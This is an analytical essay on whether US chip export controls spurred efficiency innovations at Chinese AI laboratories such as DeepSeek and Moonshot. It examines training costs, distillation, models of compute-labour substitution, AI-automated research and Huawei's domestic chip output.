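The $5.6 million figure for V3 estimates what the final training run would have cost on rented chips. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of developing the R1-type model whose outputs helped to train V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI laboratories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend most of their compute on experiments. The cost of V3's final run is therefore not comparable with an American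 company's yearly budget, which covers a whole research programme.

The reported amount of compute is plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Epoch AI's guess for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is ten times higher. Epoch AI calls that figure speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, a model released eight months before R1. If so, some of the difference reflects progress during those months that any laboratory could have used.

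### From V3 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since made their models more efficient, especially on long texts. DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one. Some of its layers apply sparse attention to the merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. With a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs.

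Moonshot instead used linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a store of fixed size. For each new token, the model looks up what the store holds for that token's key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. Older information gradually fades. A fixed store cannot hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot keeps some layers of full attention. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot found the best compromise to be three linear layers for each full one. According to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026), linear attention reduces cache memory by 75 to 90 percent and makes text generation more than six times as fast when the input is a million tokens long.

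At least one other developer has tested the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes experiments replacing an earlier kind of linear attention with Moonshot's version in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the developers adopted Moonshot's version.

*Kimi K2* (2025) introduced an improved optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, so the model learned more from each token. K3 followed in July 2026 with linear attention and a mixture of 896 experts, of which each token uses 16. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the combined gain over K2 at about 2.5 times. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure refers to how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure is Moonshot's own and reflects better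 data as well as better methods.

Moonshot and DeepSeek now use 4-bit numbers for some of their models' parameters, but not in the main stage of training. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot began using them only in a later stage, when K3 learned from examples of good answers. DeepSeek also introduced them late in training, for V4's experts. The 4-bit numbers save memory, but on current chips, calculations in DeepSeek's 4-bit format have the same peak speed as 8-bit calculations.

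The laboratories used these gains to build larger models. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, more than three times as many as K2. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses a third more parameters per token than V3 and was trained on more than twice as many tokens, which implies roughly three times as much arithmetic. Compute remained scarce despite the gains in efficiency. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026 because it had run out of compute.

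### Older ideas and American counterparts

Most of the ideas behind V3 are older than the controls. DeepSeek cites papers by Google researchers from 2017 and 2021 on mixtures of experts. In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed a way to shrink the attention cache. Research on training with numbers stored in fewer bits goes back to at least 2017, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H800's whole generation of chips.

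DeepSeek's own contributions came after October 2022. They include latent attention, a design with more, smaller experts, a new way to spread work evenly among them, and a demonstration that 8-bit training works for a very large model. The underlying ideas are older. That does not rule out induced innovation, since inventors during the cotton famine also improved existing kinds of machine, but it means the controls could at most have led DeepSeek to develop known approaches further or sooner.

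Laboratories with unrestricted access to chips pursued efficiency too. Researchers at Meta published a method in 2024 for training a model to predict several tokens at once, and DeepSeek adapted it for V3, where it made text generation 1.8 times as fast. For V4, DeepSeek adopted an attention technique that it credits to OpenAI and other outside researchers. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size using one sixth as many training tokens, according to Epoch AI. Stanford's AI Index found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3 was released.

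Brookings argued that Chinese engineers were innovating in ways that American engineers, who had plenty of compute, were not. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because the leading American companies keep most of their methods secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, so a comparison of known techniques will overstate how inventive the Chinese laboratories are relative to the American ones.

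### What DeepSeek says about scarcity

DeepSeek's engineers attribute some design choices to the H800, but they also describe their shortage of chips as one that small companies face everywhere. Zhao and colleagues contrast DeepSeek with companies that run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance as well as Google, Meta and xAI. They group DeepSeek with the French start-up Mistral, which faces no comparable export control, and present efficiency as a way for smaller teams to compete.

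DeepSeek treats limited compute as a disadvantage. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less arithmetic in training, and plans to correct this with more compute. It also found that the model's reasoning kept improving as it spent more compute on the later stages of training. Its plan to use more compute suggests that it has not found a substitute.

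The same report includes a comparison in which DeepSeek was less efficient than Google. On a set of competitive programming problems, V3.2 wrote an average of 42,000 tokens per answer, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote 22,000 and earned a higher rating. A low cost per token saves less if the model needs nearly twice as many tokens. DeepSeek calls this inefficiency a remaining challenge.

### Evidence from papers and code

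Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked at whether Chinese research as a whole had changed direction. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as compression and efficient training. After the October 2022 controls, the number of such papers from China rose relative to the number from the United States.

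Induced innovation predicts this pattern, but the comparison uses the number of efficiency papers rather than their share of each country's research. Suppose China's output of AI papers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a quarter while US output grows from 1,000 to 1,200, and 10 percent of each country's papers are about efficiency throughout. China's lead in efficiency papers then grows from 0 to 80, even though neither country has shifted its research toward efficiency. This is a serious problem because, as Jin and colleagues document, China's AI research did grow much faster than America's.

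Timing is another difficulty. The data cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to establish an earlier trend. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, which drew researchers everywhere to large language models and to the problem of running them cheaply.

Jin and colleagues also studied how often developers copied public software projects in the weeks around four US policy events. Copying of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they associated with China, compared with 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. They inferred region from the time of day, which can easily count European developers as Chinese. They also measured the use of open software, which may have little to do with new methods for saving compute. They describe an association with the controls and do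 not claim to have proved a cause.

### Distillation, earlier chips and price competition

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, offers a different explanation of how Chinese laboratories make capable models with less compute. A laboratory that distills a stronger model can learn from the results of research that the model's developer has already paid for. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

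DeepSeek distilled R1 by using it to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given result several-fold on the science test and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of data.

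Distillation can explain why a model performs well for its training cost, but not why V3 uses a smaller cache or why it needs fewer operations per token than a dense model. Those savings come from its published design. An accusation of distillation, if true, would therefore weaken any estimate of efficiency that divides test scores by training compute, but it would not explain most of the techniques in the table.

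The chips are also part of the explanation. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which the first controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China until the rules of October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence about training with slower links between chips and a fairly small cluster, but only weak evidence about training without advanced foreign chips. Brookings itself mentioned a black market in chips, remote access to computers abroad and an unsubstantiated suggestion that DeepSeek had more compute than it had disclosed. Extra chips or rented time could have supported the experiments that the V3 figure leaves out. They would also have made compute less scarce, which would have weakened the incentive that is supposed to explain the innovation.

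Price competition gives a company a reason to save compute even if it can buy every chip it wants. In China's price war, a smaller cache lets DeepSeek serve more customers with the same equipment. Saving compute does not always lead to low prices, however. K3 was the product of several years of work on efficiency, but Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute for American models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

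### Are laboratories with less compute more efficient?

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. That ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so Epoch AI looked for advantages that favour laboratories with less compute.

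It did not expect new algorithms to be such an advantage. A laboratory short of compute may try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and a richer laboratory loses more when a large training run fails. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), the modern models based on it and the first reasoning models.

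Copying other laboratories' ideas helps followers more than leaders, but not enough for them to catch up. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute. But a follower still has to work out which methods succeed and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader keeps improving its models. Leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their methods.

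Epoch AI considered distillation the most promising route. It guessed that this might make a laboratory several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times. With a fourfold gain, a laboratory with 10 units of compute would match one with 40, but would still be well behind a leader with 100. Epoch AI stressed that its evidence was limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could change its conclusions.

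Even a fourfold gain would not mean that a laboratory had recovered that much of what it lost to the controls. Part of the tenfold gap reflects differences in wealth, and a Chinese laboratory with unlimited access to chips could distil American models too. Distillation also requires someone else to have built a better model, so it cannot by itself put a laboratory that relies on it ahead.

### How to separate induced innovation from coincidence

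A convincing test would compare laboratories that are alike except in their access to chips. Mistral and DeepSeek are both small companies with a reason to economise, but only DeepSeek is subject to the controls. If scarcity caused DeepSeek's gains, its efficiency should have improved faster than Mistral's after the controls began in October 2022, once researchers allow for differences in money and staff. Within China, companies short of chips should have improved faster than those with large stocks. Two or three companies are too few for a reliable estimate, so the comparison would have to cover many laboratories.

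To measure efficiency, researchers would need to know how much compute each laboratory used to reach the same level on new tests that it could not have prepared for. They would also have to include the compute used in failed experiments and separate out the contribution of distilled data. To see whether the controls changed the direction of research, they should compare the share of work devoted to efficiency, starting several years before the controls.

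Changes in the export controls offer another test of whether they steer research, because they changed which property of a chip was scarce. The H800 had slow links between chips but full computing speed, while its successor, the H20, had fast links but much less computing speed. If the controls steer research, Chinese engineers who moved from the H800 to the H20 should have worked less on reducing communication between chips and more on reducing arithmetic. There is no reason to expect ordinary price competition to cause that shift at the same time.

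Laboratories' internal records would provide the most direct evidence. They could show when a project such as latent attention began, which alternatives the engineers rejected, and whether they would have chosen differently with more chips. The closest available evidence concerns DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism, which its engineers have explicitly attributed to a specific restriction. Mixture of experts and latent attention account for much larger savings, but the engineers have justified them on grounds of cost and performance, which would apply even without export controls.

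## Why the search for efficient algorithms itself needs compute

AI researchers need compute to find ways of saving compute, because they learn whether a method works by training models with it. DeepSeek, for example, tried 8-bit training on two smaller models before using it for V3. By contrast, the inventors who improved cotton gins in the 1860s did not need American cotton to do so. A restriction on chips gives a laboratory a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, but it also leaves the laboratory with less compute for finding them.

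How much a shortage of compute slows research depends on whether researchers can make up for the experiments they can't run. A team with fewer chips can think longer before each test, run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones early. But if an idea's value only becomes clear on a large model, the team still has to test it on one.

### What a cut in compute does to research

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a CES function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. With X for experimental compute and L for research labour, research output R is

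R = (γ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes X^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens when experimental compute falls to a quarter, if γ is 0.5 and output was 1 before the cut.

| σ | Research output with the same staff | Staff needed to restore the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.25 | No number is enough |
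| 0.5 | 0.40 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 times as many |
| 2.58 | 0.58 | 2.1 times as many |

If σ is near 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, so three quarters of the research stops and extra staff can't run more experiments. But if σ is 2.58, the laboratory can recover by doubling its staff.

Equal weights may understate the damage. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending at a leading laboratory. With γ at two thirds and σ at 1, the same cut reduces output to 40 percent of its original level, and the laboratory would need 16 times as many researchers to make up for it.

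Slower research eventually leaves a laboratory with less efficient algorithms than it would otherwise have had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses recent growth rates to estimate, very roughly, that 1 percent more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent in the long run. On that estimate, a laboratory whose research output falls to 40 percent ends up with 40 percent of the efficiency it would otherwise have reached. If it also has only a quarter of its chips, its effective compute is 10 percent of what it would have been, rather than the 25 percent it would have with the loss of chips alone.

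This calculation leaves out the stronger motive to save compute. But any shift of research toward efficiency must make up for the slowdown before it can offset the loss of chips.

The table also shows a tension in the argument that controls backfire. A shortage steers research toward saving compute only if σ is below 1, but that is also when the shortage slows research most. The elasticity for AI development as a whole is not the same as the one for research alone, but both depend on how well people can substitute other inputs for chips.

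### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They assumed that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. In that case,

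ln(X / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where w is the wage and r the price of a unit of compute.

Compute became much cheaper over the period, and firms increased their use of it by proportionally far more than its price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, firms use six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

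Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments whose size keeps pace with the firm's training runs. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

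In this invented example, the choice of unit reverses the answer. Over several years, the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. A firm comes to use six times as much compute per researcher, and its training runs become ten times as large.

| Unit | Change in price | Change in use per researcher | Change in spending per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Halves | 6 times | 3 times |
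| Near-frontier experiments | 5 times | 0.6 times | 3 times |

The firm's spending is the same in both rows. In the first row, it buys much more of an input that has become cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute that input for others. In the second, it cuts its use by only 40 percent after the price rises fivefold, which suggests that it can't easily do without experiments.

Whitfill and Wu warn that the low estimate could be badly wrong because of how they estimated research compute. They had no yearly figures, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The high estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

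In a later paper, Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive. This is partly because of the quality of the data and partly because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of the models being trained. If it does not, raw compute is the right unit.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the search for better algorithms does not depend on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) replies that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed, since a leading laboratory may now use dozens or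 hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips for one, far more than most outside researchers can get.

Forethought also estimates σ indirectly, by asking how fast research could go with today's compute and unlimited, superhumanly capable researchers. With equal weights and σ = 0.71, a value from US manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's pace. Forethought considers any limit below 10 times implausible, because such researchers could choose better ideas, shrink experiments and improve every part of the software. It therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, a laboratory that lost three quarters of its experimental compute would still need about seven times as many researchers to maintain its output.

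To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The choice of unit matters for export controls because a laboratory can choose the size of its models. If it loses three quarters of its chips and trains models a quarter as large, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, so its research need not slow down even if σ is zero. If it instead trains models as large as an unrestricted competitor's, it can run only a quarter as many experiments as before.

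### How laboratories divide their compute

Experiments use most of the compute that laboratories devote to research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are for 2024, and those for the Chinese companies cover 12 months in 2024 and 2025.

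| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never released. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on these as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from the size of the models, the price of chips and how efficiently the companies used them. The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips often sit idle between experiments.

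A laboratory can hide a loss of compute for a while by giving its final training run as much as before. If it has 100 units and uses 10 for the final run, 90 remain for everything else. After a cut to 25 units, it can still train a model of the same size, but only 15 units remain for other work, a sixth of the earlier amount. The next model might look unaffected while the research behind later models slows sharply.

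### How much compute past discoveries took

A laboratory with little compute for experiments can still make discoveries that need only small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

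About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under either of two strict limits: no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these, such as methods for spreading a model across a large cluster, still required many chips for a short time.

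Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also allows such work, since its threshold of roughly 760 H200s is nearly a hundred times as many chips as Barnett's hardware limit allows.

That margin may shrink. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware required roughly doubled. If those trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

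The estimates also leave out much of the compute used in research. Papers often omit failed attempts and the later tests that showed whether a method worked on large models. Barnett could not include the secret methods of the leading American companies, which may have required far more compute. But the researchers who published their methods were not trying to minimize compute. Under a strict limit, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner.

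### Gains that appear only at large scale

Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major breakthrough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much individual innovations contributed. An earlier study had estimated that training a language model to the same level took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time, most made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

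Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose savings grow with the amount of compute used. The main example is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

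| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |

At a scale of 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 level, the total gain may be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has mostly helped developers with a lot of compute, and that limiting compute makes the methods behind this progress both harder to discover and less useful. Josephson reached a similar conclusion with a model about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three methods that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with a factor of 10 to 50 or more for major advances that depend on scale. He expects export controls to slow the discovery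 of these major advances without stopping progress.

Yet the most important advance of this kind, the Transformer, took little compute to find. Barnett estimates that the researchers who introduced it used eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. The Transformer already beat the LSTM at small scale, so they did not need a huge training run to notice its advantage. Limits on compute are more likely to hide a method that looks useless or harmful until models become large.

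Chinese laboratories have also passed the scale at which these gains were measured or projected. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 280 times as many operations as the 2023 run in the calculation. The controls therefore leave DeepSeek able to benefit from the Transformer, but they could deprive it of later methods that produce gains only at a scale it cannot reach.

Scale also complicates the measurement of progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the developer is only adding compute. Forecasters who assume that a laboratory's methods will improve threefold a year, as the industry's did in the past, may be counting gains that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would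 not get.

The evidence for this account is only suggestive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the projections extend to about 10²³. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, especially recent gains that came without much growth in training compute. A laboratory short of chips can improve its data too, though producing artificial data takes compute.

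Induced innovation may explain why so many methods work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found these methods because they expected to have more compute each year and had little reason to look for others. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories could achieve, but there is no direct evidence yet of how large such gains would be.

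### When AI systems do the research

The CES table is based on the assumption that a chip control does not affect research labour. This assumption is becoming less true as AI systems, which also run on chips, do more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

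If AI systems did all the research, cutting compute to a quarter would also cut both experiments and labour to a quarter. Research output would then fall to a quarter at any value of σ, until better methods let the remaining chips do more. A high σ protects a laboratory only if it can replace compute with something that does not itself run on compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research that is partly automated. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The model treats the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. This value comes from an economic model of automation and was not measured in AI research.

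The formula can show the effect of chip restrictions, although Tadepalli does not study them. The laboratory in the next table employs 10 people and has enough compute for AI systems to do the work of 80 more, on tasks the systems can perform. It then loses three quarters of that compute. Research capacity is in units of one human researcher.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Capacity before the cut | Capacity after the cut | Loss |
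|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 27 | 34% |
| 80% | 85 | 30 | 65% |

When AI can do only half the tasks, human researchers are the main bottleneck, so losing chips does much less damage than when AI can do 80 percent. The same export control could therefore slow research more each year as AI takes on more tasks, even if it takes away the same number of chips.

Tadepalli's main question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. This would require two returns to be above 1. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07. The return on capability measures how quickly automation removes the human bottleneck, and the estimate is 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading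 that figure as a probability.

In this model, the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration do not depend on how many chips a laboratory has, so a restricted laboratory could also reach that point. Better software might then make up for any fixed loss of chips. But the laboratory would do less research in the meantime and get there later than it would with all its chips. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so it may be too optimistic about what a laboratory can do without that compute.

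Such acceleration does not seem to have begun. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would require research productivity to rise by 15 percent for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They put the recent figure at 9 percent, using a generous estimate from Anthropic's engineers, though they think it is rising.

More compute does not always make AI researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that agents given eight H100s in place of slower chips wrote papers that scored no better with an automated reviewer. Poor experiment design,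 rather than a lack of compute, held the agents back. At this stage, a laboratory that lost some of its AI research labour might lose little of value, but both tests involved much smaller projects than developing a leading model.

### How much followers can copy

A laboratory behind the leaders can skip some experiments by copying their methods or distilling their models. Even learning that something is possible saves compute, because researchers explore fewer dead ends.

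A laboratory can borrow many of its innovations from others. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. The true share may be even lower, since companies tend to cite their own work. If a laboratory gets 70 percent of its efficiency gains from outside and its own research slows to 40 percent of its former pace, its overall progress slows by 18 percent, rather than the 60 percent it would if all the gains were its own.

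If copying lets followers skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which is consistent with Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax distilled Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. But Z.ai, which was also behind the leaders, had a share close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one of its video models. Without its video models, its share falls to about 12 percent.

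Followers still need to run some experiments of their own, because a published method may fail on a larger model or with different data. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A follower that copies such an idea has to run the larger test itself, unless the leader has revealed the result.

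## Replacing foreign chips with domestic ones

A country that loses access to foreign chips can also make its own. In the compute model, a shortage gives companies a more dependable incentive to do this than to economise on chips. But the Biden administration also intended the October 2022 rules to keep China from making advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

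### From lost imports to a domestic industry

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, so a Chinese designer had to persuade customers to give up a better product. A ban takes that product off the market. Customers who would never have tried a Huawei chip now order one, and their money pays for more production. Factory engineers learn which steps ruin chips, so the yield (the share of chips that work) goes up. Customers find bugs in the software, and Huawei fixes them. As the market grows, each improvement earns more, which attracts more research. Acemoglu calls this the market size effect, and it favours domestic chips if σ, the elasticity of substitution between foreign and domestic chips, is above 1, as it probably is.

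Some evidence supports the early steps. The economist Jesse Schreger told the Financial Times that restricted Chinese firms become much more likely to change suppliers and invest in domestic alternatives (Columbia Business School, *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?*, 2026). Investors also expect business to move to Chinese suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* tracks share prices around the dates when the US government added Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. From ten days before the announcement to ten days after, the listed companies' Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent more than market movements would predict, and their US suppliers lost 2.93 percent. The patents that Chinese suppliers filed after the 2007 rule, which Liu and colleagues studied, also fit this account.

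Huawei's share of the Chinese market has grown. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that his company's share had fallen to 50 percent. In autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei concedes, however, that Nvidia's share is hard to establish.

The domestic share of chips can rise, however, while the total supply shrinks. Suppose a country buys 1 million foreign chips and 200,000 domestic ones in a year, roughly as China did in 2024. If a ban cuts imports to 100,000 and domestic output doubles to 400,000, the domestic share rises from 17 to 80 percent, but the total falls from 1.2 million chips to 500,000. To offset the ban, domestic producers have to replace the lost computing power, and they can hold most of the remaining market without doing so.

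### How many chips China makes, and how fast they are

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI analysis by Blablová and Rahman (2025), cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 of the 910B and its successor, the 910C, in 2025. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, for CSIS, projects 1.9 million chips over the two years, more than three times the 600,000 total in those reports.

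Part of the difference may come from what analysts count. Huawei's 910B contains one die (a piece of silicon carrying the circuits) and the 910C contains two of the same dies, so the number of dies can be much higher than the number of finished chips. Many of those dies were also made outside China. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped more than 2 million of them to Huawei's shell companies after the controls had begun. TSMC says it followed the rules. A count of Ascend chips from those years therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make.

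David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. By peak speed, that is about 210,000 to 530,000 910Cs. At its annual conference in September, Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months but admitted that it still could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The chip will go on sale in 2027 and still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

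Whether Chinese chips are catching up depends on the starting year. Blablová and Rahman stress that the best Chinese chip was about ten times slower than the best Western one in 2018 and only three times slower in 2025. But their data show a quite different trend from 2019 onward. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Year | Huawei's best chip | Best Western chip | Huawei's speed relative to the Western chip |
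|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 910A: 256 | V100: 125 | 2.05 |
| 2020 | 910A: 256 | A100: 312 | 0.82 |
| 2022 | 910B: 376 | H100: 989 | 0.38 |
| 2024 | 910C: 752 | B200: 2,250 | 0.33 |

In 2019 Huawei had a chip, made by TSMC, that was on paper twice as fast as Nvidia's best. US restrictions then forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, and it fell behind. Another Chinese designer, Biren, introduced the BR100 in 2022. It was nominally a little faster than Nvidia's H100, but the controls cut Biren off from TSMC, and it never made the chip in large numbers. Chinese engineers could evidently design competitive chips, at least by the crude measure of nominal speed, but they had no factory at home that could make them.

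Blablová and Rahman also thought that the next generation of Chinese chips might match foreign ones in memory bandwidth, which had grown by 24 percent a year in Chinese chips and 13 percent in others. That looks too hopeful, because the B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C, and closing that gap would take about ten years at those growth rates.

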